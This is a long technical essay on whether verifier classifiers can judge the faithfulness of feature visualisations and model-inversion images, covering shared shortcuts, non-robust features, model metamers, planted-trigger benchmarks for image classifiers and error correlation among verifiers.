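The videos of people stepping backwards are poor pictures of kicking, but good pictures of what one classifier had learned about kicking. A verifier score depends only on how well an input shows the class. To treat it as evidence about the inverted network, a researcher needs an argument with several steps, which papers usually leave unstated:

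1. The verifier assigns the synthesised input to the target class.
2. It does so only when the input contains features of that class.
3. Those features came from the inverted network and from nowhere else.
4. So the inverted network has learned the features and uses them to recognise the class in real inputs.

A bias common to both networks can make a meaningless image pass, in which case the argument fails at step 2. Even if every image that passes as a goose does have a beak, the beak may have come from something other than the inverted network. And a network that responds to a beak in a synthetic image may not rely on beaks in photographs.

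### Recognisable images and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if people find it satisfying, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) credits this distinction to Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). A verifier score is closer to a measure of plausibility, except that a network judges the visualisation instead of people.

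A visualisation is faithful if it shows what the inverted network responds to in real inputs, whether or not it looks natural. Without the restriction to real inputs, any image that the inverted network scores highly would count as faithful, including the television static that AlexNet recognised with 99% confidence.

Nobody can observe faithfulness directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers therefore use proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. That thesis is about language models, but the problem is the same for images.

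### Where the recognisable content comes from

Almost every method uses some information besides the inverted network's response to the target class. For step 3, it matters whether that information is specific to the class. The averages used by MACO and DeepInversion and the verifier statistics used by LEAPS cover all classes at once, so they cannot provide the appearance of a particular class, such as a volcano. But VITAL's reference photographs and LEAPS's real video show the target class, so they may contribute a good deal to a recognisable object.

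An experiment with VITAL shows how this can happen. Görgün and colleagues made images of "agaric", a type of mushroom, in two ways. The standard version matches the activations of the photographs. The other first weights each activation by its relevance, an estimate of how much it contributes to the network's output for the class. The weighted version shows little more than the cap and the colour of the spore print, which suggests that the network ignores the stem. The standard version shows more of the mushroom and is easier for people to understand. Görgün and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between readability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning. The CLIP scores in their comparison of methods, including 66.6% for ResNet-50, come from the standard version. For agaric, at least, the network probably doesn't use part of what makes that version recognisable.

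Image generators make the source of the content even harder to trace. *ProDG* (2026) produces typical examples of a classifier's classes by optimising prompts for FLUX, an image generator. Its selling point is that it needs no access to the classifier's training data, which may be confidential in fields such as healthcare. But FLUX has learned from a great many images of its own. A generator that can already draw all 1,000 ImageNet classes needs only to know which one to draw, and that takes very little information:

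$$\log_2 1000\approx 10\ \text{bits}$$

A classifier that recognises volcanoes by their smoke alone could supply those ten bits, and the generator would add the mountain. Fel and colleagues left generator-based methods out of their benchmark because a learned model of natural images would inevitably improve FID and the plausibility score. Görgün and colleagues consider generators promising for photorealism, but warn that their artefacts could make the images less faithful.

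Control experiments could measure the outside contribution. For VITAL or LEAPS, a researcher could repeat the procedure on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about volcanoes. If $f$ is the trained network, $f_0$ the random one and $S_g$ the verifier score, the difference

$$S_g(f)-S_g(f_0)$$

is the part of the score that depends on training. This control would not work for a generator, because a random network could not select the class in the first place. There, the better choice is a classifier with a known shortcut, such as one that has learned to recognise boats by the water. If the images still show complete boats, the boats came from the generator.

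### Visualisations and photographs inside the same network

Even when all the content comes from the inverted network, step 4 needs a link to real inputs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this link in *Don't trust your eyes*. They reasoned that a good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. If it produces the output "cat" through different units, it does not explain how the network recognises cats.

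They used Inception-V1, an ImageNet classifier, and the Fourier method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert. They picked ten classes at random and made ten visualisations of each. Then they recorded the activations in each layer and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between pairs of images. This correlation is 1 if two images rank all the activations in a layer in the same order, and about 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. (They estimated that comparing photographs across all 1,000 classes would take about 1,800 years of computing.)

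Two baselines give the correlations a scale. Let $s_{\text{same}}$ be the average correlation between photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{diff}}$ the average between photographs of different classes, and $s_{\text{vis}}$ the average between visualisations and photographs of the same class. The normalised similarity in a layer is

$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

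A value of 1 means that a visualisation of a cat resembles cat photographs as much as they resemble one another, and 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. The value stayed close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity led to the same conclusion.

Geirhos and colleagues tested whether any unusual image might produce activations this different from those of ImageNet photographs. They recalculated the baselines with photographs from two other collections, one of which, NINCO, contains no ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two NINCO photographs of the same class still produced more similar activations than a visualisation and an ImageNet photograph did. So an ordinary change of subject matter does not explain the result, though the visualisations may be much stranger than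 anything in NINCO.

The comparison method could explain some of the difference. The correlation matches activations value by value, and the largest layer has 802,816 values (64 channels at each of 112 by 112 positions). An image with five small, scattered cats could therefore correlate poorly with a photograph of one large cat, even if the same channels respond to both. The baselines partly account for this because photographs also differ in layout, but visualisations often repeat one motif across the whole image. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much layout matters.

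The result also covers only one method and one fairly old network. In *Prototype Generation*, Tagade and Rumbelow (2023) replied with a method whose images, by their measurements, produce activations similar to those of natural images. DeepInversion and VITAL might also do well on the test, but their losses already reward natural activations, so a good result would be weaker evidence for them. Görgün and colleagues compared late-layer activations for five breeds of dog. VITAL's images lay in the middle of the photographs of the right breed, while those from MACO and the Fourier method lay far from all the photographs. DeepInversion's images also lay among the right photographs, although Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them. An image can therefore have fairly natural activations and still be hard to recognise.

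A verifier score cannot replace this test, because it depends on the verifier's activations, not the inverted network's. The test is also not sufficient by itself. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. One of its units responds only to the grass, but the unit's visualisation shows a realistic cow on grass. The image would pass their test and presumably a verifier too.

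### What the strongest response reveals about the others

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what a visualisation can guarantee. Suppose a researcher knows exactly which inputs produce a unit's strongest and weakest responses, and knows the values of those responses, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The researcher wants to predict the unit's response to some other image.

Always guessing the value halfway between the two is wrong by at most

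$$\frac{f_{\max}-f_{\min}}{2}$$

and this guess doesn't require seeing any visualisation. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no other rule can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule and any unit, there is another function with the same two extreme inputs and responses for which the rule is wrong by at least this much, and a neural network can compute that function.

Their proof uses very simple functions whose input is a single number between 0 and 1. One function stays at 0 until the input reaches one half, then climbs steadily to 1. Another climbs to 1 by one half and stays there. Both take their lowest value at 0 and their highest at 1, so their visualisations could be identical, but at one half the first gives 0 and the second gives 1. A researcher could not even tell from such a visualisation whether the response to a given image is nearer to the strongest or the weakest. Exact prediction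 is possible only for very restricted functions, such as a straight line in one variable.

The theorem is about the worst case. Training may rarely produce units whose responses a sensible observer cannot predict, and Geirhos and colleagues leave open how often it does. They note that people who see visualisations can predict better than chance which of two photographs excites a unit more, at least when the two responses are very different. But the theorem rules out a guarantee, and a verifier cannot restore it, because the verifier is a different function and its response to the visualisation places no limits on how the inverted network responds to anything else.

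Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. They recommend visualisations for exploring ideas about a network but not for confirming them.

### Faithful images that should fail

A second network should not recognise a mistake that only the first one makes. Fel and colleagues concede this about their own measures, writing that a visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal spurious features, and might then get lower scores.

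In the experiments with MACO, removing the crops, the noise and the mask worsened FID but raised the target's logit from 5.12 to 11.7, so FlexiViT responded more strongly to the less natural images. A method tuned for natural appearance may therefore avoid some of the patterns that the network responds to most strongly. The higher logit doesn't prove that the less natural images were more faithful, since noise can also raise a logit.

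Faithfulness and the verifier's answer can combine in four ways:

| | Passes the verifier | Fails the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful** | The network recognises zebras by their stripes, and the image shows stripes | The network has learned that a fork means "cicada", and its image of a cicada shows a fork |
| **Unfaithful** | The network recognises cows by the grass, and the image shows a cow | The image is mostly noise, which raises the logit by a route that photographs do not take |

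The zebra may well be a real case, because Görgün and colleagues found that the hidden units most relevant to a ResNet-50's "zebra" output respond to stripes and fur. The fork comes from an experiment described below. The early images in the DeepInversion run on uithub are probably an example of the noise. ResNet-50 recognised all of them and MobileNet-V2 very few, and the high batch-normalisation penalty shows that their activations were still far from those of photographs.

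How much a pass should change a researcher's mind depends on how often each kind of image passes. Let $a$ be the share of faithful images that pass and $b$ the share of unfaithful ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{unfaithful}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{a}{b}\times\frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose a faithful visualisation passes with probability $a$ = 0.9 and an unfaithful one with probability $b$ = 0.2, roughly the rate at which AlexNet and GoogLeNet agreed on fooling images. A pass multiplies the odds of faithfulness by 4.5, and a failure divides them by eight. If a generator or real photographs supply the content, $b$ may also be 0.9, and the result doesn't change the odds. If the inverted network relies on a cue that no other network uses, $a$ may be only 0.1. With $b$ at 0.2, a pass then halves the odds, and a failure raises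 them slightly. Researchers looking for unknown faults don't know which of these cases applies.

### Hidden units

Hidden units have no class label, so the test mostly cannot be applied to them. Fel and colleagues state that all three of their scores apply only to output logits. Geirhos and colleagues tested the last layer because it is the only layer where it is certain what each unit should respond to.

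This excludes some of the most informative images. Görgün and colleagues found that the hidden units most relevant to "pineapple" respond to groups of fruit, probably because many training photographs show pineapples among other fruit. They take this as a sign of overfitting.

For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues used two other measures. Let $h(x)$ be the unit's activation for image $x$. The first measure, AUC, is the probability that a synthetic image $\hat{x}$ activates the unit more strongly than a control photograph $x$:

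$$\text{AUC}=P\big(h(\hat{x})>h(x)\big)$$

The other measure, MAD, is based on the difference between the unit's mean activation on synthetic images and on the controls, which were the 50 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most. Across 90 units of a ResNet-50, VITAL had an AUC of 0.56 and a MAD of 0.16. MACO had 0.26 and −0.97, and the Fourier method had 0.31 and −0.81. The MACO and Fourier images activated the units less than the control photographs did, even though both methods maximise activation.

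These results are weak evidence about faithfulness. VITAL matches its images to the 50 image patches that activate the unit most, which are much the same kind of image as the controls. A perfect match would give an AUC of 0.5 and a MAD of 0, and VITAL came close to both. Like the own score, both measures also rely entirely on the network under study, so they provide no outside check.

### Planted features

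A researcher who has planted a feature in a network knows what a faithful image should show. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark on this idea. They retrained a ResNet-50 so that each of 12 triggers would make it predict a particular wrong class. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face for "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as a jellybean texture that makes the network classify a piggy bank as a "ruler". The other four were ordinary objects, including a fork for "cicada".

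The patches worked on 92% to 98% of test images and the styles on 82% to 100%, but the objects on only 31% to 43%. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. None of the four objects is an ImageNet class, so a verifier trained on ImageNet has no label for the fork and would not classify it as a cicada.

Casper and colleagues tested nine methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each method produced 100 images per trigger, and the team kept the ten with the best loss. They then surveyed 1,000 people, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the images from all nine. Participants picked each trigger from eight options, so random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time.

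No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time on average, and none revealed the styles. The Fourier method had no convincing success. Visualising the output unit with a small pattern-generating network was among the better approaches, along with three methods from research on adversarial attacks. Images of the ten hidden units with the most influence on the target class helped less than images of the output unit.

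CLIP also answered the same questions. This was a kind of verifier test in which the correct label was the trigger, not the target class. CLIP did worse than people and was less consistent, so even with the right label, an automatic judge missed some of what people could see.

Real faults may be harder to find than the benchmark's triggers, because retraining tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and class. The benchmark also has only twelve triggers, and its multiple-choice format may have affected the results. Casper and colleagues do not treat a failure as strong evidence that a method is useless. MACO, DeepInversion and VITAL were not among the nine methods tested, so we cannot tell from the results whether methods with high verifier scores are also better at finding planted features.

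### A second network used to find differences

A follow-up contest suggests that optimising for recognisability can be a hindrance. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes entries that tried to beat the earlier best result of 49%. Entrants could also use any method to try to identify four secret triggers, which were a spoon (for "lawn mower"), a carrot ("drum"), a chair ("coho salmon") and a potted plant ("punching bag").

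Tagade and Rumbelow entered a version of their method and found three of the four planted features. They had noticed that maximising the logit tended to hide the planted feature behind the stronger natural features of the class. Changing the objective reduced this problem but did not remove it. The retrained network can still recognise real cicadas, so an image of an ordinary cicada would be faithful to part of what the network learned. It would probably pass a verifier even though it missed the planted fork.

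RFLA-Gen2, the entry by Yun and colleagues, set the new record and found all four secret triggers. It trains an image generator to make patches that cause the network to classify photographs as the target class, and it penalises patches that resemble that class, which a verifier would accept. FEUD, an entry by Moore and colleagues, has a similar penalty and found three of the four.

*TextCAVs*, the only other entry to find all four, measures how strongly a class output responds when the activations move in the direction of a word such as "carrot". It makes no images. It came third overall, according to *TextCAVs* (2024). An expert can try words one by one, or a program can test the same words on both the altered network and an ordinary ImageNet network and keep those to which only the altered one is sensitive. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the altered network with an unaltered one.

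Both methods can use a second network to look for disagreement, whereas a verifier test counts agreement as success. Looking for disagreement suits the contest because the planted triggers were the main difference between the two networks, but it would not reveal a mistake that both had learned from the same ImageNet photographs.

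## Why two networks can accept the same wrong image

Two classifiers often make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. Most of the networks in the comparisons above learned from ImageNet. If nearly all its photographs of boats showed water, each of these networks could learn to treat water as evidence of a boat. They also learned from the same labels, including the wrong ones, and for the same task, which rewards any cue that separates the classes. Similar architectures make certain cues easier to learn, which could make X3D-S more likely to accept wrong images made from networks built like it. Two classifiers that start from the same pretrained weights also start with the same learned cues.

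### Shared and private cues in a linear example

Suppose that networks A and B each compute their score for "boat" as a weighted sum:

$$A=s+2b+3n_A,\qquad B=s+2b+3n_B$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the boat's shape in the image and $b$ the strength of a watery background. The other two, $n_A$ and $n_B$, are the strengths of two faint noise patterns, and each network responds to only one of them. The input has length one, which keeps the scores finite and means that the squares of the four strengths add up to 1.

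The best input for A sets each strength in proportion to A's weight for it:

$$(s,b,n_A,n_B)=\frac{(1,2,3,0)}{\sqrt{14}}$$

A gives this input a score of $14/\sqrt{14}\approx3.74$. B does not respond to $n_A$, so it gives the input a score of only $5/\sqrt{14}\approx1.34$. B's low score reveals the noise, which makes up 64% of the input's squared length.

If a regulariser suppresses A's noise pattern, the best remaining input is $(1,2,0,0)/\sqrt5$, and both networks give it $5/\sqrt5\approx2.24$. The gap between the two scores has disappeared, but 80% of the input's squared length is background. Both networks would give 2 to an input containing only water and 1 to an input containing only the boat's shape, and B's agreement with A doesn't reveal this. This kind of verifier exposes quirks specific to one network but misses shortcuts that both networks share.

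The example assumes that the two noise patterns have nothing in common. If they overlap, with a cosine similarity of $c$, B gives A's original noisy input

$$\frac{5+9c}{\sqrt{14}}$$

With $c=0.5$ this is 2.54, more than B's output for the cleaned-up input. The verifier test therefore depends on how much separately trained networks respond to the same meaningless patterns.

### Non-robust features

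They share quite a lot of them, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Their definitions cover the case of two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it goes with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right]\ge\rho>0$$

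It is robustly useful if this survives the worst small change $\delta$ that an attacker may make to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\,f(x+\delta)\right]\ge\gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature predicts the class in ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change that people hardly notice.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They took CIFAR-10 images, picked a random target class for each, and altered the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned the image to that class. Then they gave the image the target's label, so a picture that plainly showed a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for training on the original data and 10% for chance.

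One objection is that the alterations may contain faint traces of visible features, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that this could account for a small part of the result. This makes it harder to explain a second version of the experiment, in which a fixed rule determined the target from the original class, so that every dog, for example, became a "cat". A network that relied on what people can see would learn to call dogs cats and do badly on the test, but the network still got 43.7% right.

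This explains why adversarial images often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another. If both networks learned the same non-robust features from the data, an alteration that reverses those features affects both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on mislabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial images. Some patterns, though, affect only one network. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial images that do not transfer and found that a network could not learn to classify well from them.

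An optimiser that raises the score for "volcano" can use non-robust features as easily as smoke and lava, and a verifier may then classify the image as a volcano even though no person can see one in it. Regularisers reduce this risk, but Ilyas and colleagues point out that making visualisations look natural also hides features the network uses, so the image becomes easier to read but less faithful to the network.

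*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general these features are. It reports that they work well for networks trained with labels but are hardly usable under three kinds of self-supervised training, which uses images without labels. Adversarial images also hardly transferred between networks trained in these different ways. If the same holds for CLIP, which learned from captions, it would help explain why CLIP recognised far fewer of DeepInversion's images than the ImageNet classifiers did.

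*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) adds that transfer depends on where the alteration is made. Pixel alterations made using one classifier worked about as well, or slightly worse, on others. Alterations to a network's internal activations barely transferred, except occasionally in the first layer. Networks therefore seem to have incompatible internal encodings of images but respond to some of the same patterns in the pixels. DeepInversion, MACO and LEAPS all produce pixels, so any patterns they exploit reach the verifier.

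### Backgrounds that mislead many classifiers

Unlike a non-robust feature, a shortcut such as water behind a boat is visible to people, though they wouldn't accept the water as a boat. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) provides the closest measurement of how widely classifiers share such shortcuts. Li cut eight kinds of object out of photographs and pasted them onto eight kinds of background, making 100 composites for each of the 64 combinations.

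Li divided 40 ImageNet classifiers into two halves and used the first half to find the hardest pairing, which gives each kind of object its own background so that accuracy is as low as possible. Li then tested this pairing on the other half with new photographs, leaving out six of the 20 classifiers because pasting an object back into its own photograph already changed their number of correct answers too much. The remaining 14 classified 43.7% of the composites correctly, compared with 50.3% when the same objects and backgrounds were paired at random. So backgrounds that mislead one group of classifiers also mislead classifiers that weren't used to choose them.

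Most of the average drop in accuracy came from two combinations, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. In the first half's results, accuracy on aeroplanes was 51 percentage points lower in front of buildings than on plain grey, but only 4 points lower in front of clouds. Accuracy on trucks was 21 points lower on the sea. When Li removed the four labels involved, the remaining pairing still lowered accuracy, but the estimate was too uncertain to meet the study's criterion. Shared shortcuts may therefore be severe for a few classes and negligible for many others, and a verifier score averaged over 1,000 classes would hardly show the difference.

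The experiment supports only part of the linear example. In the example, a suitable background adds to the score. In Li's data, wrong backgrounds lowered accuracy, but no background clearly raised it by more than one point over plain grey. Images could still pass on background alone, because an optimiser can exaggerate a background far beyond anything in a photograph, but these results are not evidence that a picture of clouds will pass as an aeroplane.

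### The dispute over texture

The best-known claim about a common bias, made in 2019, is that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet favour texture over shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and others made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a boat covered in the texture of a chair. The networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape. If the claim is right, two such networks could both accept a patch of fur as a cat.

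Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the design of this experiment. The supposed textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. They covered the background as well as the object, which gave them an advantage in networks that add up evidence over the whole picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased them towards shape.

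Instead of setting two cues against each other, Burgert and colleagues weakened one at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture with a filter that preserves edges. To disturb shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A grid of three by three mainly disrupts the overall outline, and one of six by six also breaks up the parts. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures, for 20 people and some of the networks tested:

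| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 |
| MobileNetV3 | 76.1 | 79.5 | 21.7 |
| CLIP (transformer version) | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 |

The basic ResNet-50 keeps about four fifths of its accuracy when smoothing removes most of the texture, but loses nearly three quarters when shuffling breaks up local shapes. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, and that better training makes them rely on it less. Their evidence has weaknesses too. Smoothing leaves some texture behind, shuffling adds artificial edges, and most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with great confidence.

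A verifier is therefore less likely to accept fur alone as a cat than the 2019 claim suggests. When Burgert and colleagues weakened two cues at once, accuracy on everyday photographs was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and nearly vanished with only colour. Networks also fail on the shuffled pictures where people succeed, and this difference would make a verifier reject good images more often than accept bad ones.

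The result does not carry over to every field. Smoothing texture reduced performance the most for classifiers of satellite and aerial photographs, and converting images to greyscale reduced it badly on most of the medical datasets. Two classifiers of tissue samples might both accept an image with the right stain colour but no recognisable tissue.

### Model metamers

Cues that both networks share make the verifier test too lenient, but they would matter little if most meaningless images depended on quirks of a single network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) collected the best evidence on this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, because they showed the same synthetic images to people and to other networks.

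A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations as a real photograph at some stage of a network, although the two may look nothing alike. The name comes from vision research, where metamers are physically different colours that people cannot tell apart. Feather and colleagues made metamers with the reconstruction procedure described earlier, starting from noise and running 24,000 steps. They left out the regulariser because it would have hidden the differences they wanted to measure.

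The researchers kept a metamer only if its activations matched the photograph's far better than those of randomly paired training images matched each other, and the network assigned both pictures to the same class. They used 25 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. In earlier laboratory sessions with the same task, people had classified about 89% of natural photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

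Metamers from the early stages looked much like the original photographs. Many from the last stages looked like noise, and people's accuracy fell close to chance, while the network that produced them still recognised them as well as the photographs. This happened with all ten standard networks tested, including five trained on datasets larger than the standard ImageNet. Networks trained without labels gave similar results. So did networks trained on pictures with altered textures, which suggests that a preference for texture is not the cause. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks*, later found similar behaviour in networks that process graphs instead of pictures.

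Feather and colleagues then passed each network's metamers to all the others. The 28 other networks generally failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet-50, just as people had. Across 219 stages of the visual networks, the average rate at which other networks recognised a stage's metamers correlated strongly with the rate at which people did. The same was true of 144 stages of networks that recognise spoken words. Feather and colleagues conclude that the meaningless content, which would be $n_A$ in the linear example, is mostly peculiar to the network that produced it.

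Adversarial training made the metamers easier to recognise, both for people and for other networks. This training alters each image to fool the network and trains it to give the correct label anyway. Random alterations of the same size had no such benefit. A smoothness penalty during synthesis helped with an ordinary AlexNet, but less than adversarial training did. Because other networks' recognition improved along with people's, Feather and colleagues argue that adversarial training removes quirks specific to one network rather than replacing them with others. But metamers from the last stages remained harder to recognise than photographs for every network they tested.

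A network's degree of robustness does not seem to determine how well humans recognise its metamers. Across all the visual networks, resistance to adversarial attacks correlated with human recognition ($\rho=0.73$), but mostly because adversarially trained networks did better on both. In a separate set of only adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant.

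### When other networks can stand in for people

These results support the verifier test. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* that other models are as well suited as people to evaluating metamers, which slightly overstates the evidence. The correlation compares averages over many images and networks, and the stages range from near-copies of photographs to apparent noise. Almost any reasonable judge would rank those extremes in the same order. It is much less certain that a single verifier can tell which of two similar methods makes clearer images.

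Metamers also suit the test well because they differ mainly in how much private content they contain, which a second network is good at detecting. A class visualisation made with a strong regulariser has already lost its private noise, like the second input in the linear example. If every method in a comparison removes that noise, the remaining differences may lie in cues that the networks share, and a verifier's agreement is then weak evidence of what people would see. Tuning settings to raise a verifier score makes this more likely, because it selects for whatever both networks respond to.

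Lukas and colleagues remove content specific to one network by matching the activations of several networks in turn. Their program takes ten steps on one network before moving to the next, for 40,000 steps in all. An image that matches the activations of four networks cannot depend much on the peculiarities of any one. When they used four convolutional networks of different designs, the late-stage metamers were recognisable, and most networks outside the set recognised them fairly well. In most of their earlier experiments, other networks had recognised fewer than 20% of late-stage metamers.

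Adversarially trained transformers, by contrast, produced joint metamers that looked very natural but that other networks recognised poorly. Lukas and colleagues suggest that these images lack fine details that convolutional networks need. They judged naturalness by inspection and with automatic measures, so the disagreement between networks and people is less well established than Feather's results. If the disagreement is real, a verifier can reject an image that people would find convincing.

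Adversarial training doesn't make verifiers independent of each other. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar regions of an image even when their architectures differ, while pairs that include an ordinary classifier show almost no such similarity. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) attributes this to the fact that adversarially trained classifiers all rely on visible parts of objects.

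### How much a second verifier adds

To measure how far two classifiers fail on the same images, one has to allow for chance, because two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) introduced a measure for this called error consistency, which is Cohen's kappa applied to right and wrong answers:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

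Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of images on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their errors were independent. Suppose each is right 80% of the time. Then $c_{\text{exp}}=0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.84, then $\kappa$ is 0.5, and both classifiers are wrong on 12% of images instead of the 4% expected under independence.

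When two classifiers differ in accuracy, $\kappa$ cannot reach 1. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time can agree on at most 80% of images, so $\kappa$ can be at most 0.41. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) mentions a proposal to rescale the measure for this reason.

Even people are not very consistent with each other in which pictures they get wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports an average $\kappa$ of 0.49 between two people. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 between people and networks. The studies used different images, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a network is at best a somewhat poorer substitute for a human judge than another person.

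*Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) measured the correlation of errors among 17 models that answer questions about pictures. On 20,001 questions, the average correlation was 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Using different families therefore reduced the correlation, but most of it remained.

These figures allow a rough estimate of what extra verifiers achieve. Let $b$ be the probability that one verifier accepts a meaningless image, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between two verifiers' verdicts on such images. The probability that both accept is

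$$b^2+\rho\,b(1-b)$$

If each verifier accepts unfaithful images at the rate assumed earlier, $b=0.2$, two independent verifiers would both accept 4% of them. Two verifiers whose verdicts have a correlation of $\rho=0.53$ would both accept 12.5%.

For more than two verifiers the correlation alone does not determine the answer, so some model of the shared error is necessary. A simple one assumes that in a share $\rho$ of cases all the verifiers respond to a common cue and give the same verdict, and that otherwise they judge independently. All $n$ then accept with probability

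$$\rho\,b+(1-\rho)\,b^n$$

| Verifiers that must all accept | Independent | $\rho=0.53$ | $\rho=0.67$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12.5% | 14.7% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
| 6 | 0.006% | 10.6% | 13.4% |

The second verifier removes many of the false positives, but the next four remove very few. Adding more verifiers never brings the false-positive rate below $\rho b$, because they all accept the images that exploit the shared cue. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because Bugaud's correlations come from questions about real photographs and $b$ depends on the images and the verifier. Later studies of reconstructed faces measured this dependence directly.

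Averaging the verdicts runs into the same limit. The average of $n$ verdicts with correlation $\rho$ is as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Six verifiers with $\rho=0.53$ count as 1.6, and infinitely many would count as 1.9. Bugaud uses a different measure, based on the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, and arrives at 2.9 independent voters for all 17 models.

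Choosing the most accurate networks as verifiers may make this problem worse. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) compares ten models that classify pixels in hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light. The average overlap between two models' errors was 0.471, but it rose to 0.537 among the four best models, despite their very different designs. If errors were independent, the overlap would be lower among models that make fewer errors. In one run, all ten models misclassified the same 1,779 pixels, nearly all of them from two classes.

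*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency in text models. Models gave the same wrong answer more often when they were more accurate, came from the same company or shared an architecture. The clearest case of inherited error involved an image-and-text model and a text-only model related to the one it was built on. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

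An extra verifier helps most if it lacks the cue that the others share. Suppose a third network in the linear example ignores backgrounds and computes $C=s+3n_C$. It scores the watery input at only $1/\sqrt5\approx0.45$, whereas A and B both scored it at 2.24. It scores a plain boat shape at 1, so it is the only one of the three that scores the boat higher than the watery input. Adding more copies of B instead would not have helped, because they would also have accepted the watery input.

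## False positives measured on reconstructed faces

Privacy researchers, who run the verifier test on face recognisers, have the most direct measurements of how often it accepts images it should reject. Each class is a person, and the verifier score is called attack accuracy. The verifier is trained to identify people using the same private photographs as the inverted network, and a reconstructed face counts as a success if the verifier identifies it as the right person. No human check is required, so a face can pass even if it looks like someone else.

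*Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) compares reconstructed faces with real photographs of the people they were supposed to show. It covers 27 set-ups. In 26 of them, the inverted network recognises celebrities, either the 530 people in the FaceScrub collection or 1,000 people from the larger CelebA collection. In the other, it recognises dog breeds. The images come from five published attack methods that all use an image generator, so nearly every output looks like a face or a dog. Four set-ups add a defence, a change to the network's design or training intended to make reconstruction harder.

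The judge was Gemini 2.0, a commercial Google model that accepts images as well as text. For each reconstruction, Gemini received four randomly chosen photographs of the target person and was asked whether all the pictures showed the same person, with instructions to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses. Judging 71,880 images this way cost about $21.

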